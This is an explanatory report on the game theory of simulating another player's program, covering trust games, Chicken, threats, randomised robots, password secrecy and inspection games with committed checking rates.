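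When simulation is free, the original equilibrium holds only if the simulator is certain that the other player will choose left. With any chance of a mistake, she does better to simulate every time, and the other player then switches to right. If someone pays her to simulate, the only remaining outcome is the one in which the other player chooses right. She then earns 1 plus the subsidy, so a subsidy of less than 1 leaves her worse off than if she couldn't simulate.

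The same thing happens in Chicken, where two players each choose whether to yield or stand firm. Suppose both get 0 if both yield, and both get −10 if both stand firm and crash. If only one stands firm, that player gets 1 and the other gets −1. The original game has three equilibria. The simulator wins in one, the simulated player wins in another, and in the third each player stands firm 10 percent of the time and earns −0.1 on average.

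With subsidised simulation, the simulated player stands firm because it knows the simulator will see this and yield. The simulator gets −1 plus the subsidy, and the other two equilibria disappear. Kovařík and colleagues say that in games of this type, the change can be bad, neutral or good for the simulator, depending on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached.

Simulation can help the simulator in the battle of the sexes, where two people want to spend an evening together but prefer different events. Each gets 2 at their own favourite event, 1 at the other's, and 0 if they go to different events. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each averages only 2/3. A simulator who has to go along with the other's choice does better, getting 1. In Chicken, however, a player always gets more in the equilibrium where both randomise than by yielding to an opponent who stands firm,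 so subsidised simulation helps the simulator only if the subsidy makes up the difference.

When simulation in Chicken has a small positive cost c, the equilibrium in which the simulator wins still exists, because neither player randomises in it. There is also a variant in which the simulated player occasionally stands firm, hoping that the simulator will simulate. When c is 0.09, the simulator simulates 9 times in 11 and otherwise stands firm, while the simulated player stands firm 1 percent of the time. In this variant, simulating encourages the aggression that the simulator might have hoped to deter.

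Threats work in a similar way. A research agenda on conflict between AI systems by the Effective Altruism Foundation describes a game between a threatener and a target. The threatener can commit, at some cost, to carrying out a threat, and the target can commit to giving in or refusing. In one equilibrium, the threatener makes the threat and the target gives in. In the other, the threatener makes no threat because the target would refuse.

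If someone pays the target to simulate the threatener, the equilibrium that favours the target disappears, because the threatener commits to the threat, knowing that the target will see the commitment and give in. Paying the threatener to simulate the target instead removes the equilibrium that favours the threatener, because the target commits to refusing and the threatener, seeing this, has no reason to make the threat.

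Subsidised simulation helps both players when they agree about which equilibrium is best. In a stag hunt, two hunters can together catch a stag worth 4 to each, or each can catch a hare worth 3 alone. Both hunting hares is an equilibrium, because a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If one hunter always simulates the other, the simulated hunter chooses the stag, and the hare equilibrium disappears.

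Simulation deters Bobble from defecting because Alice's best replies are to trust a cooperating program and walk out on a defecting one. In the prisoner's dilemma, her best reply does not reward cooperation. In Chicken and the threat game, it rewards the player who stands firm or makes a threat, so she may do better by refusing to simulate or by binding herself to a reply she would not otherwise choose. A player who hopes to deter by simulating should therefore first work out her own best replies.

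The assumption that the simulator always makes her best reply may be too strong for people. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People typically refuse unfair splits, even though any positive share is better than nothing. A simulator who acted this way could deter more than the model allows. The agenda also mentions that a threatener can make a threat credible by removing the option to back down or by attaching a penalty to backing down. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption limits where the results apply.

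### When both players need a secret

In some games, cooperation depends on keeping something hidden from the simulator. Kovařík and colleagues describe a founder who invites a partner to join a start-up. If the partner agrees, the business succeeds and each earns 100. The partner puts the profit in a savings account with a four-letter password. The founder can leave the account alone or try to guess the password. A correct guess gives the founder 200 and the partner −10. A wrong guess sends the founder to jail, giving the founder −999 and the partner 123.

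There are 456,976 possible passwords, and guessing is worthwhile only if the founder has at least about a 92 percent chance of being right. Without simulation, the founder therefore leaves the account alone, and both players earn 100.

If the founder can simulate the partner's choice of password for less than 100, theft pays more than honesty. The partner then expects to lose 10, which is a reason to refuse. In the model, the founder pays for the simulation before learning whether the partner has agreed, so the partner still agrees occasionally. The founder simulates 10 times in 11, and the partner agrees with probability c/100, where c is the cost of simulating. When c is 7, the project goes ahead 7 percent of the time, the founder earns 7 on average, and the partner earns nothing on average. Both would prefer a cost above 100, because the founder would then never simulate.

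Another example combines the start-up with the unfair guessing game, so that the players can profit only if simulation is possible but costly. Either player can walk out, leaving both with 0. If the founder trusts the partner, the partner chooses between the start-up and a guessing game for stakes of 150, with so many numbers that the founder almost never guesses correctly without simulation. If simulation is impossible, the partner would choose the guessing game, so the founder walks out. If simulation is free, the founder would win the guessing game or steal the start-up's profit, so the partner walks out.

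The simulation fee has to be low enough that the founder will pay it to guard against the guessing game, but too high to be worth paying just to steal 100. A fee c between 100 and 180 meets both conditions. If the partner chooses the guessing game with probability (c − 100)/200, the founder is indifferent between simulating and trusting without simulating. If the founder simulates about 26 percent of the time, the partner is indifferent between the two games. The founder still steals the profit whenever the simulation shows the partner choosing the start-up, because the fee has already been paid.

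| Cost of a run (c) | What the partner does in the best equilibrium | Founder's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Walks out | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | Chooses the start-up half the time, otherwise walks out | 50 | 0 |
| 101 | Chooses the start-up 99.5% of the time, otherwise the guessing game | 98.75 | 71 |
| 140 | Chooses the start-up 80% of the time, otherwise the guessing game | 50 | 71 |
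| Above 180 | Gets no offer, because the founder walks out | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that the partner loses 10 from theft, as in the password game. Kovařík and colleagues report a checking rate of 1/4 and a payoff of 75 for the partner at a cost of 101, which is consistent with the partner losing nothing from theft. They also print a deviation rate of 1/400, but their payoffs give 1/200. These differences don't affect their conclusion that both players can prefer an intermediate cost.

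The partner would benefit from a harsher penalty for being caught in the guessing game. If the partner lost 300 instead of 150 whenever the founder looked, checking about 15 percent of the time would be enough to deter the partner from always choosing that game. The founder would then steal from the start-up less often, and the partner's average payoff would rise from 71 to about 84.

### Working out in advance whether inspection helps

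Since simulation can help or harm, Kovařík and colleagues advise checking its effect before introducing it or changing its cost. They show that this check is easy when the cost is positive and below the first breakpoint and the game has generic payoffs, which in practice means that no two outcomes give a player the same payoff. A computer can then find every equilibrium in time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table.

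In these games, each player uses either one move or a mixture of two. When they mix, the simulator combines simulating with one ordinary move, and the simulated player combines a baseline move with one deviation. For each baseline, a computer needs to check only two deviations: the most attractive of those that rely on being simulated and the most attractive of those that rely on not being simulated. If each player has 100 moves, it has to solve at most 200 small games and check that neither player would prefer some other move.

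Many realistic games contain ties. In Alice's game, for example, the payoff from walking out is 0 whatever the program would have done. That game is small enough to solve by hand, but larger games with ties can be as hard to solve as any game. Kovařík and colleagues prove this by building an arbitrary game into a trust game, so that the players play the arbitrary game whenever the simulator trusts blindly and the simulated player defects. Finding the trust game's equilibria with simulation then requires finding the equilibria of the arbitrary game.

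It is also co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium that is at least as good for both players as every original one. This means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses a game in which simulation always gives the simulator a fixed payoff x and gives the other player more than any original equilibrium does. Simulation then adds such an equilibrium only if no original equilibrium gives the simulator more than x, and checking this is already known to be hard.

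These results concern the worst case, so someone deciding whether to allow inspection can often still work out the answer for a particular game, especially a small one. To do so, they need to know the players' payoffs and the cost of a simulation. The calculation lists the equilibria but doesn't predict which one the players will reach. In Alice's game, the list includes the equilibrium where she walks out unless someone pays her to test.

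Whether simulation helps also depends on what it reveals. If it shows only the probabilities of the other player's moves, it may not help both players even in a generalised trust game, and deciding whether it does is again hard (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*).

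## Testing a program that acts at random

Alice's $7,000 test showed her exactly what Bobble's program would do with her money. A test cannot show this if the program draws a random number when it acts. Alice may learn that the program cooperates 90 percent of the time, but not whether it will cooperate this time. In 2025, Kovařík and colleagues studied this weaker kind of test, which reveals only the probabilities of the other program's moves, and called it mixed-strategy simulation. The earlier sections covered pure-strategy simulation, which reveals the move itself.

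### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors against Alice, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The robot uses an internal random number generator to play each move with probability 1/3. With pure-strategy simulation, Alice foresees the move and wins every game. With mixed-strategy simulation, she learns only these probabilities, which don't help her choose.

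Bob could instead build three robots, each with its own fixed move, and send one at random. Each move is as likely as before, but now either kind of test gives Alice the win, because Bob made the random choice before she tested the robot. Bob is therefore better off with the single robot.

He can also combine the two. Suppose that 70 percent of the time he sends the robot that always plays rock, and otherwise he sends the random one. Rock then comes up 80 percent of the time, and paper and scissors 10 percent each. If Alice doesn't test, she plays paper and averages 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. With mixed-strategy simulation, she beats the rock robot and breaks even against the random one, which also averages 0.7, so the test doesn't help her. A pure-strategy test would raise her average to 1.

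A mixed-strategy test is worth its cost to Alice only if Bob varies which robot he sends and she would answer the robots differently. If he always sends the same one, she already knows its probabilities in equilibrium, so a test tells her nothing new. Every equilibrium of the original game therefore survives at any positive cost. With pure-strategy simulation, the friend who chose between two cafés with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 could keep doing so only if a simulation cost at least 2. If the friend's program picks the café randomly at the last moment, that equilibrium survives at any positive cost.

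Unseen random draws also limit programs that simulate each other. Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs cannot produce every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem unless they share a source of randomness.

### How trust unravels

The main example is a smaller version of Bobble's offer. Alice can lend $100,000 to a robot that Bob owns. If it cooperates, it makes a profit of $40,000, which they split. If it defects, it keeps the loan. In thousands of dollars, the payoffs are:

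| Payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If a test reveals the robot's move and costs 2, the method from Bobble's game gives an equilibrium in which Alice tests 80 percent of the time and the robot defects 2 percent of the time. Alice earns 17.6 and Bob earns 20.

Suppose the test reveals only the robot's cooperation rate x. If Alice trusts the robot, she earns 20x − 100(1 − x) = 120x − 100 on average, so she trusts it after a test whenever x is at least 5/6, or about 83.3 percent. When she trusts it, Bob earns 100 − 80x on average, so he earns more when the robot cooperates less.

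| Cooperation rate | Alice's reply after a test | Alice's payoff after the fee | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Trust | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | Trust | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| 85% | Trust | 0 | 32 |
| 83.3% | Trust | −2 | 33.3 |
| 83% | Walk out | −2 | 0 |

Bob might start with a robot that always cooperates, but he would be tempted to switch to one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, because Alice will not turn down an average profit of 18.8 over a 1 percent risk of defection. By the same reasoning, he would keep lowering the rate to 85 percent, where she just recovers the fee.

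Bob can cut the cooperation rate even further, to 83.3 percent. By the time Alice decides whether to trust the robot, she has already paid for the test, so she only compares trusting with walking out. At 83.3 percent, both give her the same expected payoff. Kovařík and colleagues assume that she trusts the robot when the two are tied. If she walked out instead, Bob could keep her trust by cooperating very slightly more often.

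Bob never loses by replacing a more cooperative robot with the one that cooperates 83.3 percent of the time. He earns more if Alice tests the robot or trusts it without testing, and the same if she walks out. But if Bob never sends a more cooperative robot, Alice's best reply to any robot she might find earns her 0 before the fee. She then loses 2 every time she tests, so she stops testing. If there is any chance that she trusts the robot without testing, Bob sends one that always defects, so she walks out and both earn nothing.

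Lowering the fee for a test doesn't help, because a test that earns Alice nothing isn't worth even a dollar. In Bobble's game, a lower fee made defection rarer, but here Bob's robot takes all of Alice's profit in advance.

Bob might want to pay the testing fee himself, because if tests were free, there would be an equilibrium in which Alice always tests and Bob always sends the 83.3 percent robot, earning 33.3 while she earns nothing. But Kovařík and colleagues doubt that a subsidy could make testing truly free, because Alice would be tempted to analyze the robot carelessly and keep part of the money.

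Bob would also gain if his robots could not draw random numbers. Each robot would then either always cooperate or always defect, so a test would reveal its move, and he could earn 20 instead of 0. This works only if he cannot put the random draw back in, because otherwise a robot that defects 1 percent of the time would again be better for him than one that never defects.

In the model, Alice learns the exact probabilities for a single fee. She might learn them by reading the code, but each run of the robot shows her only one action. A robot that cooperates 83.3 percent of the time would cooperate in all of ten test runs about 16 percent of the time. Kovařík and colleagues leave tests based on repeated samples to future work.

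### An option to trust the robot partially

Mixed-strategy simulation helps if Alice has an option between full trust and walking out. Suppose she can register her business in places with higher taxes but safer banks, which halves the profits and limits what the robot can steal to 25. The robot can't tell whether she has chosen full or partial trust.

| Payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
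|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it fully** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice trusts it partially** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Partial trust earns Alice 10x − 25(1 − x) = 35x − 25. Full and partial trust earn her the same when 120x − 100 = 35x − 25, which gives x = 75/85, or about 88.2 percent. (The paper gives 88.3 percent and a fraction equal to 7.5, which cannot be a probability.) Partial trust earns her the same as walking out when x = 25/35, or about 71.4 percent.

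Bob now has a reason to stop at 88.2 percent. If a test shows that rate, Alice trusts the robot fully and Bob averages 29.4. If it shows a lower rate, she trusts the robot only partially and he gets about 11.8. At 88.2 percent Alice earns 5.9, which is enough to cover a fee of 2.

But Bob can't send that robot every time. If he did, Alice would know its rate without testing, so she would save the fee, and he could then send a robot that always defects. In equilibrium, he sends the 88.2 percent robot most of the time and an always-defecting one with probability p. Alice sometimes tests the robot and otherwise trusts it partially.

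We can find p, the probability that Alice faces the always-defecting robot, by comparing her payoffs from testing and not testing. Against the 88.2 percent robot, both options earn her 5.9 before the fee. Against the always-defecting robot, testing saves her 25. She is willing to mix when the expected saving, 25p, equals the fee of 2, so p is 8 percent.

Bob must also be willing to mix. If Alice tests with probability q, the 88.2 percent robot earns him 29.4 when she tests and 11.8 when she doesn't. The always-defecting robot earns him 0 when she tests and 25 when she doesn't. The two are equal when

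29.4q + 11.8(1 − q) = 25(1 − q),

which gives q = 9/29, or about 31 percent.

Alice earns 3.41 on average whether she tests or trusts partially, and no other option earns her more. Trusting the robot fully without a test would earn her −2.59, because 8 percent of the time the always-defecting robot would take 100 from her. Walking out would earn her 0.

Bob could choose any cooperation rate from 0 to 100 percent, but only four need checking. As long as Alice's reply to a test stays the same, he does at least as well by cooperating less, so his best choice is the lowest rate that still gets a given reply.

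| Cooperation rate | Alice's reply after a test | Bob's payoff if she tests | Bob's payoff if she doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Full trust | 20 | 10 | 13.10 |
| 88.2% | Full trust | 29.41 | 11.76 | 17.24 |
| 71.4% | Partial trust | 14.29 | 14.29 | 14.29 |
| 0% | Walk out | 0 | 25 | 17.24 |

Bob uses the two rates that earn him 17.24, and every other rate earns him less. Both players do better than if they never dealt with each other. But counting both robots, Bob's side defects almost 19 percent of the time. If a test revealed the actual move, the equilibrium with a 2 percent defection rate would exist in this game too, and Alice would earn 17.6 instead of 3.41.

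When the fee is c, Bob sends the always-defecting robot with probability c/25, and Alice's payoff is about 5.88 − 1.24c. She profits if c is below 100/21, or about 4.76. Bob earns 17.24 at any fee below that limit, so he has no reason to reduce the fee further once it is under the limit.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that a similar equilibrium exists in a whole class of games with several levels of trust. The simulated player usually defects as often as it can without losing the simulator's full trust, and sometimes defects every time. When the simulator doesn't test, she uses the second-highest level of trust worth considering.

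The result has two conditions. First, some lower level of trust must offer Alice a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. Here she risks 25 to gain 10 with partial trust, compared with 100 to gain 20 with full trust. If partial trust exposed her to a loss of 50, it would be no better than tossing a coin between full trust and walking out. Bob could then lower the cooperation rate to 83.3 percent again and leave her with no expected gain.

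Second, Bob must earn at least about 17.6 when Alice fully trusts the 88.2 percent robot. Otherwise he would prefer to send the 71.4 percent robot and settle for partial trust. Alice would earn 0 on average from that robot, so she would have no reason to pay for a test.

### A robot that sees Alice's move

Partial trust helps only because the robot can't detect it. If the robot could detect, before acting, how far Alice trusts it, Bob could program it to defect whenever she trusts it partially and to cooperate 83.3 percent of the time when she trusts it fully. Full trust would earn her 0 and partial trust −25, so after testing the robot she would choose full trust, and Bob would earn 33.3 instead of 29.4.

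Kovařík and colleagues prove that mixed-strategy simulation never adds an equilibrium that both players prefer in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before replying. The simulated player can make all but one of the simulator's moves as unattractive as possible, and on the remaining move concede just enough to match the payoff the simulator can guarantee herself anyway. The simulator therefore cannot earn more than that by testing, and the fee leaves her with less.

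The proof assumes that the simulated player never picks a reply when another would be better for both players. The simple trust game is a special case of this result. The robot acts only if Alice lends it the money, so being able to see her decision makes no difference.

### Choosing between two projects

A test can also be worth running because Alice learns which project Bob will choose and can choose the same one. In another example, each player chooses one of two projects or opts out. A player who opts out gets 1. If they choose different projects, both get 0. If they choose the same one, they play a trust game. If Bob cooperates, each gets 20, and if he defects, Alice loses 99 and Bob gets 40. Alice can instead walk out at that stage, in which case Bob loses 99 and she gets 10 in the first project or 9 in the second.

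Without a test, Bob would defect in either project, so Alice would walk out and he would lose 99. He therefore opts out, and so does she, and each earns 1.

If Alice can test, Bob again defects as often as she will tolerate, which is with probability 10/119 in the first project and 11/119 in the second. Her payoff is then 10 or 9, the same as she would get by walking out. This is still much better than the 0 she gets if she goes to the wrong project, so a test that tells her which one he has chosen is worth running.

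Bob earns about 21.7 in the first project and 21.8 in the second, so he slightly prefers the second, while Alice slightly prefers the first. In equilibrium, he usually chooses the first, and with a fee of 2 he chooses the second with probability 2/9. Alice tests the robot 129 times in 130 and otherwise goes to the first project and trusts it. She earns 7.8 and Bob earns 21.7. If he sent a robot that always defected, she would almost always discover it and walk out, and he would lose about 98 on average.

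Kovařík and colleagues prove that equilibria like this exist if the players have different favourite projects and Bob loses enough when Alice walks out. But they warn that this equilibrium is less stable than the one with partial trust. If Bob chose his own favourite too often, Alice would test every time, and he would then always choose it. She would no longer need to test, and both would eventually opt out.

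In games where players must coordinate but trust is not a problem, a test can help them avoid the worst results of choosing at random, though the outcome will be no better than if they had agreed on the right option in advance.

### Keeping a password secret

Pure-strategy simulation ruined the start-up in the password game because the founder could learn the partner's password and steal the profit. With mixed-strategy simulation, if the partner's program picks the password at random when it opens the account, the founder learns only that all 456,976 passwords are equally likely. Guessing is still not worth the risk, so both players can go ahead and earn 100.

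Kovařík and colleagues combine a smaller password game with the partial-trust game. Bob puts whatever he gains into an account with one of three passwords. If Alice guesses the password, she gets the money and a small bonus, but a wrong guess costs her twice as much. If the three passwords are equally likely, guessing loses her money on average. Either player can opt out, which leaves both with −200.

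If Alice can see the draw for a small fee, she can always steal the money. When the fee is below 0.1, Bob opts out at least 90 percent of the time, which is terrible for both of them. If she can see only the probabilities, the password stays safe and they can reach the partial-trust equilibrium, which gives both of them more than the 0 they would get without simulation. Revealing the draw therefore helps in the simple trust game but does harm when the simulated player has something to protect.

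### Why there is no simple rule

In general, it is NP-hard to tell whether mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that both players strictly prefer to all the original ones. As with pure-strategy simulation, no known method is fast in every case. The problem is just as hard if the aim is to raise only one player's payoff, the total payoff, or the lower of the two payoffs.

The proof by Kovařík and colleagues starts from a known hard problem. Given a network with two groups of points, can you choose k points from each group so that every chosen point in one is linked to every chosen point in the other? They turn this into a game in which each player names a point in their own group, and both earn 1 if the points are linked. If a player names any point with probability above 1/k, the other player gains by naming the same point, so each player must spread their choices over at least k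 points. Both can earn 1 only if the network contains the required sets, and otherwise they earn 0.

The players can also choose to play either of two identical trust games. When a test is available, Bob picks one of these games at random and cooperates, and Alice always tests to find out which one he picked. She earns 1 − c and he earns 1. Simulation therefore improves on the original game only if the network does not contain the required sets, and deciding whether it contains them is the hard problem.

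Small games are still manageable. Bob has infinitely many robots to choose from, but only a finite number matter, as with the four rates in the partial-trust game. The number that matter can grow exponentially with the number of moves the robot can make.

### Why small defections go unpunished

Alice can retaliate only by trusting the robot less, and she does this only if it benefits her. In the simple trust game, it benefits her only when the robot defects more than one time in six, because a robot that defects less often still makes her money on average. Bob can therefore defect up to that limit without penalty.

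A better alternative makes Alice stricter but doesn't make testing worthwhile. If the bank paid her 14 in interest, she would accept a robot only if it defected at most 5 percent of the time. Bob would then send one that defects exactly 5 percent of the time, which would earn her 14 on average. She could get the same from the bank without paying the testing fee.

Oesterheld's program for the prisoner's dilemma copies the action it observes, whether or not that is its best reply, so an opponent that defects 1 percentage point more often faces defection almost 1 percentage point more often.

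Alice has no such code. If she learned from a test that a robot cooperates 99 percent of the time, she would lose 18.8 on average by walking out, and Bob knows she wouldn't do it. To make him cooperate every time, she would have to commit in advance to refusing any robot that ever defects.

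## Committing to run the opponent at random and to punish what is found

To stop Bob from lowering his robot's cooperation rate, Alice must commit, before he builds it, to how often she will test it and how she will respond to the result. Committing to both makes defection unprofitable and costs her less than testing it without a commitment.

### The checking rate that removes the gain

Against a program that simulates with probability q and retaliates, always defecting earns (1 − q)T + qP on average. This is no better than the R from cooperating if

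q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a program gains by defecting when its opponent doesn't simulate it, and the denominator is what a defector loses if its opponent simulates it. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/3.

The cost of a run, c, doesn't appear in the condition because the opponent doesn't pay it. The simulator does, but in only one game out of three, so she earns 3 − c/3 against an opponent that cooperates. By this report's calculation from the same payoffs, that is more than the 1 she would get from mutual defection as long as c is below 6, which is twice the payoff from mutual cooperation.

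The condition assumes that the opponent either always cooperates or always defects. This assumption is harmless in Oesterheld's version of the game, where the opponent's average payoff is linear in its cooperation rate, but it matters with another common set of payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0. The formula then gives a threshold of 1/2, but an opponent that defects one time in ten can still profit against a program that checks 60 percent of the time and copies the move it sees. It averages 3.014, slightly more than the 3 from steady cooperation (calculated for this report).

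An opponent that rarely defects gains T − R, or 2, each time it defects. Each time a run shows a defection, the program retaliates in a game where the opponent will probably cooperate, so the opponent gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of R − S. To deter small amounts of defection, the checking rate must therefore be at least (T − R)/(R − S), which is 2/3 here. A program that copies what it sees has to check at the higher of the two rates.

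The program could also run the opponent twice and cooperate only if both runs show cooperation. Cooper and colleagues do this in another game, using a separate stream of random numbers for each run. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two runs bring the required checking rate back down to 1/2. But this takes an average of one run per game, more than the two-thirds of a run needed for single checks at the higher rate. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a program usually can't take several independent samples of its opponent without risking that the runs never end. Their example avoids this because the opponent doesn't run any other program.

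### What a harsher punishment saves

If a caught defector gets payoff Z instead of P, the threshold becomes (T − R)/(T − Z). The lower Z is, the less often the simulator has to run the opponent.

Ticket checks on public transport work this way. They are an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether an inspectee obeys a rule that the inspectee would gain by breaking. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes a version in which a passenger either buys a ticket or risks a fine. The temptation T, the payoff for travelling without a ticket and not being checked, is 0. The payoff R for buying a ticket is minus the fare, and the payoff Z for being caught without one is minus the fine. The passenger is indifferent when the checking rate equals the fare divided by the fine, which is 5 percent for a fare of 3 and a fine of 60.

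Avenhaus started from a 1997 newspaper report in which Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. In the model's equilibrium, where the operator doesn't commit to a checking rate, fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. Munich's checking rate was close to the equilibrium rate, which is the fare divided by the fine, so the rate didn't explain the shortfall. Avenhaus's explanation is that the checks were not truly random. Regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start work, and the inspectors took too little account of how passengers differ in when and how much they travel.

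Bobble's case shows how much a harsher punishment could save. The figures are this report's own calculations from the payoffs of Alice's game, in thousands of dollars, and assume that she has committed to both the rate and the punishment.

| What a caught company ends up with | Checking rate needed | Alice's payoff | Honest company's average loss if 1 test in 100 wrongly accuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
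| 0 (Alice walks out) | 83.3% | 19.17 | 0.21 |
| −100 | 50% | 21.50 | 0.63 |
| −1,000 | 10.9% | 24.24 | 1.11 |

The last column shows one reason not to make the punishment as harsh as possible. With a harsher punishment, Alice tests less often and so makes fewer false accusations, but each one does so much more harm that the overall harm increases. An honest company might refuse to deal with her on such terms.

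The game also limits punishment, because a program can use only the moves available to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent that defects gets at least 1 whatever the other player does, so no program can lower the threshold below 1/3. Alice can fine or expose Bobble only if some contract or court adds that option to her game.

### Announcing the rate in advance

In inspector leadership, the inspector chooses a checking rate first and the inspectee responds. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the field to studies of arms control in the 1960s and argue that leadership applies naturally to it. A state can't announce that it will break a treaty it has signed, but the inspector can announce how often it will inspect. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, credits the idea to Michael Maschler in 1966 and imagines a roulette wheel that decides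 whether to inspect, with a probability the inspectee can verify.

Von Stengel proves that in games with two moves on each side, the inspector commits to the same inspection rate as in the equilibrium without commitment, but the inspectee now complies every time instead of only most of the time. The inspector's payoff rises, and the inspectee's stays the same. The inspectee is indifferent at exactly that rate, but compliance is its only stable response because the inspector could raise the rate slightly and make compliance strictly better.

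Alice's game meets the conditions of this result, so a binding promise to test five times in six raises her payoff from 16.25 to about 19.17. At that testing rate, she averages −22.5 against a defecting program and 19.17 against a cooperating one, a difference of about 41.7. Without the promise, Bobble would defect in 7 percent of cases. Preventing this raises her average payoff by 2.92, which is the whole gain from committing.

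Announcing a rate slightly too low hurts her far more than announcing one slightly too high. At 84 percent she earns 19.12, and each additional percentage point costs her only 0.07 in fees. Even testing every time would earn her 18, which is better than the equilibrium without commitment. But at 83 percent, just below the threshold, Bobble would always defect and she would lose almost 23. If she isn't sure exactly how much Bobble could gain by stealing, she should therefore leave some margin above the threshold.

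The advantage of committing grows with the price of a test.

| Cost of a test (c) | Alice's payoff without commitment | Alice's payoff with a rate of 5/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.75 | 24.17 |
| 7 | 16.25 | 19.17 |
| 15 | 6.25 | 12.50 |
| 20 | 0 | 8.33 |
| 28 | 0 | 1.67 |

Alice stops testing when the fee reaches 20 if she can't commit, but with commitment she profits until it reaches 30 (calculated here). At a fee of 28, she loses 3 whenever she tests and then invests, but the tests make it safe to invest without testing one time in six, and she earns 25 each time she does. Commitment also removes the equilibrium in which she walks out, provided Bobble believes her announcement and writes its program after hearing it.

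Committing first does not help every inspector. In the ticket game, suppose each check costs 1.5. Without a commitment, 2.5 percent of passengers travel without a ticket, and the operator earns 2.925 per passenger. If the operator announced a check rate just above 5 percent, everyone would pay, and it would earn about 3 − 0.05 × 1.5 = 2.925, the same amount (calculated for this report). Fines exactly replace lost fares, so the operator has no financial reason to care whether passengers pay. Von Stengel's result requires the inspector to be better off when the inspectee complies. Alice is, because Bobble's theft costs her 100 and catching it brings her nothing.

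### A limited number of runs

A simulator may also have a fixed number of runs to spread over several games. Von Stengel studies an inspector who can make only a few inspections over a longer series of periods. The inspectee can see each inspection, and the game ends if the inspector catches a violation.

Suppose an inspector has one inspection to use over three periods, and the inspectee wants to violate only once. A successful violation is worth 1 to the inspectee and getting caught is worth -1. Under von Stengel's formula, the inspector checks in the first period with probability 1/4. If the inspection is still unused, the inspector checks in the second period with probability 1/3 and in the third for certain.

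The inspectee expects 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 from violating in the first period. Waiting has the same expected payoff, because there is an even chance that the inspector will use the inspection in the first two periods and leave a later period with no inspection left. When the inspector has committed to these rates, the inspectee therefore obeys the rule while the inspection remains and breaks it once the inspection has been used. If a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as a missed one, the inspector loses 0.5 on average with the commitment and 0.8 without it.

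A program that can run its opponent only a few times faces the same difficulty if the opponent can count the runs. Retaliation deters defection only while at least one run is left, so the program should avoid revealing how many remain.

The inspector in this game also doesn't learn about violations in periods without an inspection. Von Stengel therefore sets the penalty in proportion to the reward from each violation, so that the same schedule of checks works regardless of which violations the inspector has missed. He proves that the checking rate would otherwise depend on how many violations the inspectee still intends to commit.

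### Inspectors who sometimes raise false alarms

Avenhaus considers a treaty inspector whose tests sometimes indicate a violation when the state has complied. These false alarms leave both sides worse off, so if the state always complied, the inspector would prefer not to inspect, just as Alice stops testing a company she knows to be honest. Full compliance is therefore not an equilibrium.

The outcome changes if the inspector always inspects and announces in advance how sensitive the test will be. A more sensitive test misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms. The state complies once the expected penalty for a violation, minus the expected gain from a missed one, exceeds its expected loss from false alarms. The inspector chooses the least sensitive test that meets this condition. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, reach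 a similar conclusion for inspections spread over time, where the inspector tells the inspectee the procedures beforehand.

Arms control officials have often objected that such models assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is an equilibrium without working out what a state would gain by deviating.

### Refusing a robot that defects one time in a hundred

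In the model of Kovařík and colleagues, Alice has to commit both to a rate of checking Bob's robot and to rejecting robots that would earn her a profit. If she only announces the checking rate, she still accepts a robot that defects some of the time.

Suppose she commits to test the robot with probability 0.8, to refuse any robot that ever defects, and to trust it without a test otherwise. The rate comes from the same formula, since T is 100, R is 20 and a refused robot earns 0, which gives 80/100. If the robot always cooperates, Bob earns 20. If it cooperates at any lower rate x, he gets nothing when she tests and 100 − 80x when she doesn't, so he averages 20 − 16x. (These figures are worked here.)

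| Robot's cooperation rate | Bob's payoff if Alice replies as she likes after every test | Bob's payoff if she has committed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 20.8 | 4.2 |
| 83.3% | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| 0% | 0 | 20 |

The first small reduction, from 100 to 99 percent, now lowers Bob's payoff by almost 16 instead of raising it by 0.8, so the unravelling never starts. At a checking rate of 0.8, Bob earns as much from a robot that always defects as from one that always cooperates, and a slightly higher rate makes cooperation better for him. Alice then earns about 18.4, compared with nothing when she is free to reply as she likes.

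The rule may be too strict if no robot is perfectly reliable. Alice could instead accept any robot that cooperates at least 99 percent of the time. Bob would then send one that cooperates exactly 99 percent of the time, and she would earn about 17.2. Each percentage point of defection she allows lowers her payoff by about 1.2, so she should allow only as much as accidental faults make necessary.

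The calculation also assumes that Alice learns the robot's exact probabilities for one fee. If each run shows only one move, a robot that cooperates 99 percent of the time will almost always pass the check. If Alice ran the robot once before every loan and lent only if it cooperated, Bob's expected payoff would be x(100 − 80x), where x is the robot's cooperation rate. His payoff would be highest, at 31.25, when the robot cooperated 62.5 percent of the time, and Alice would lose money.

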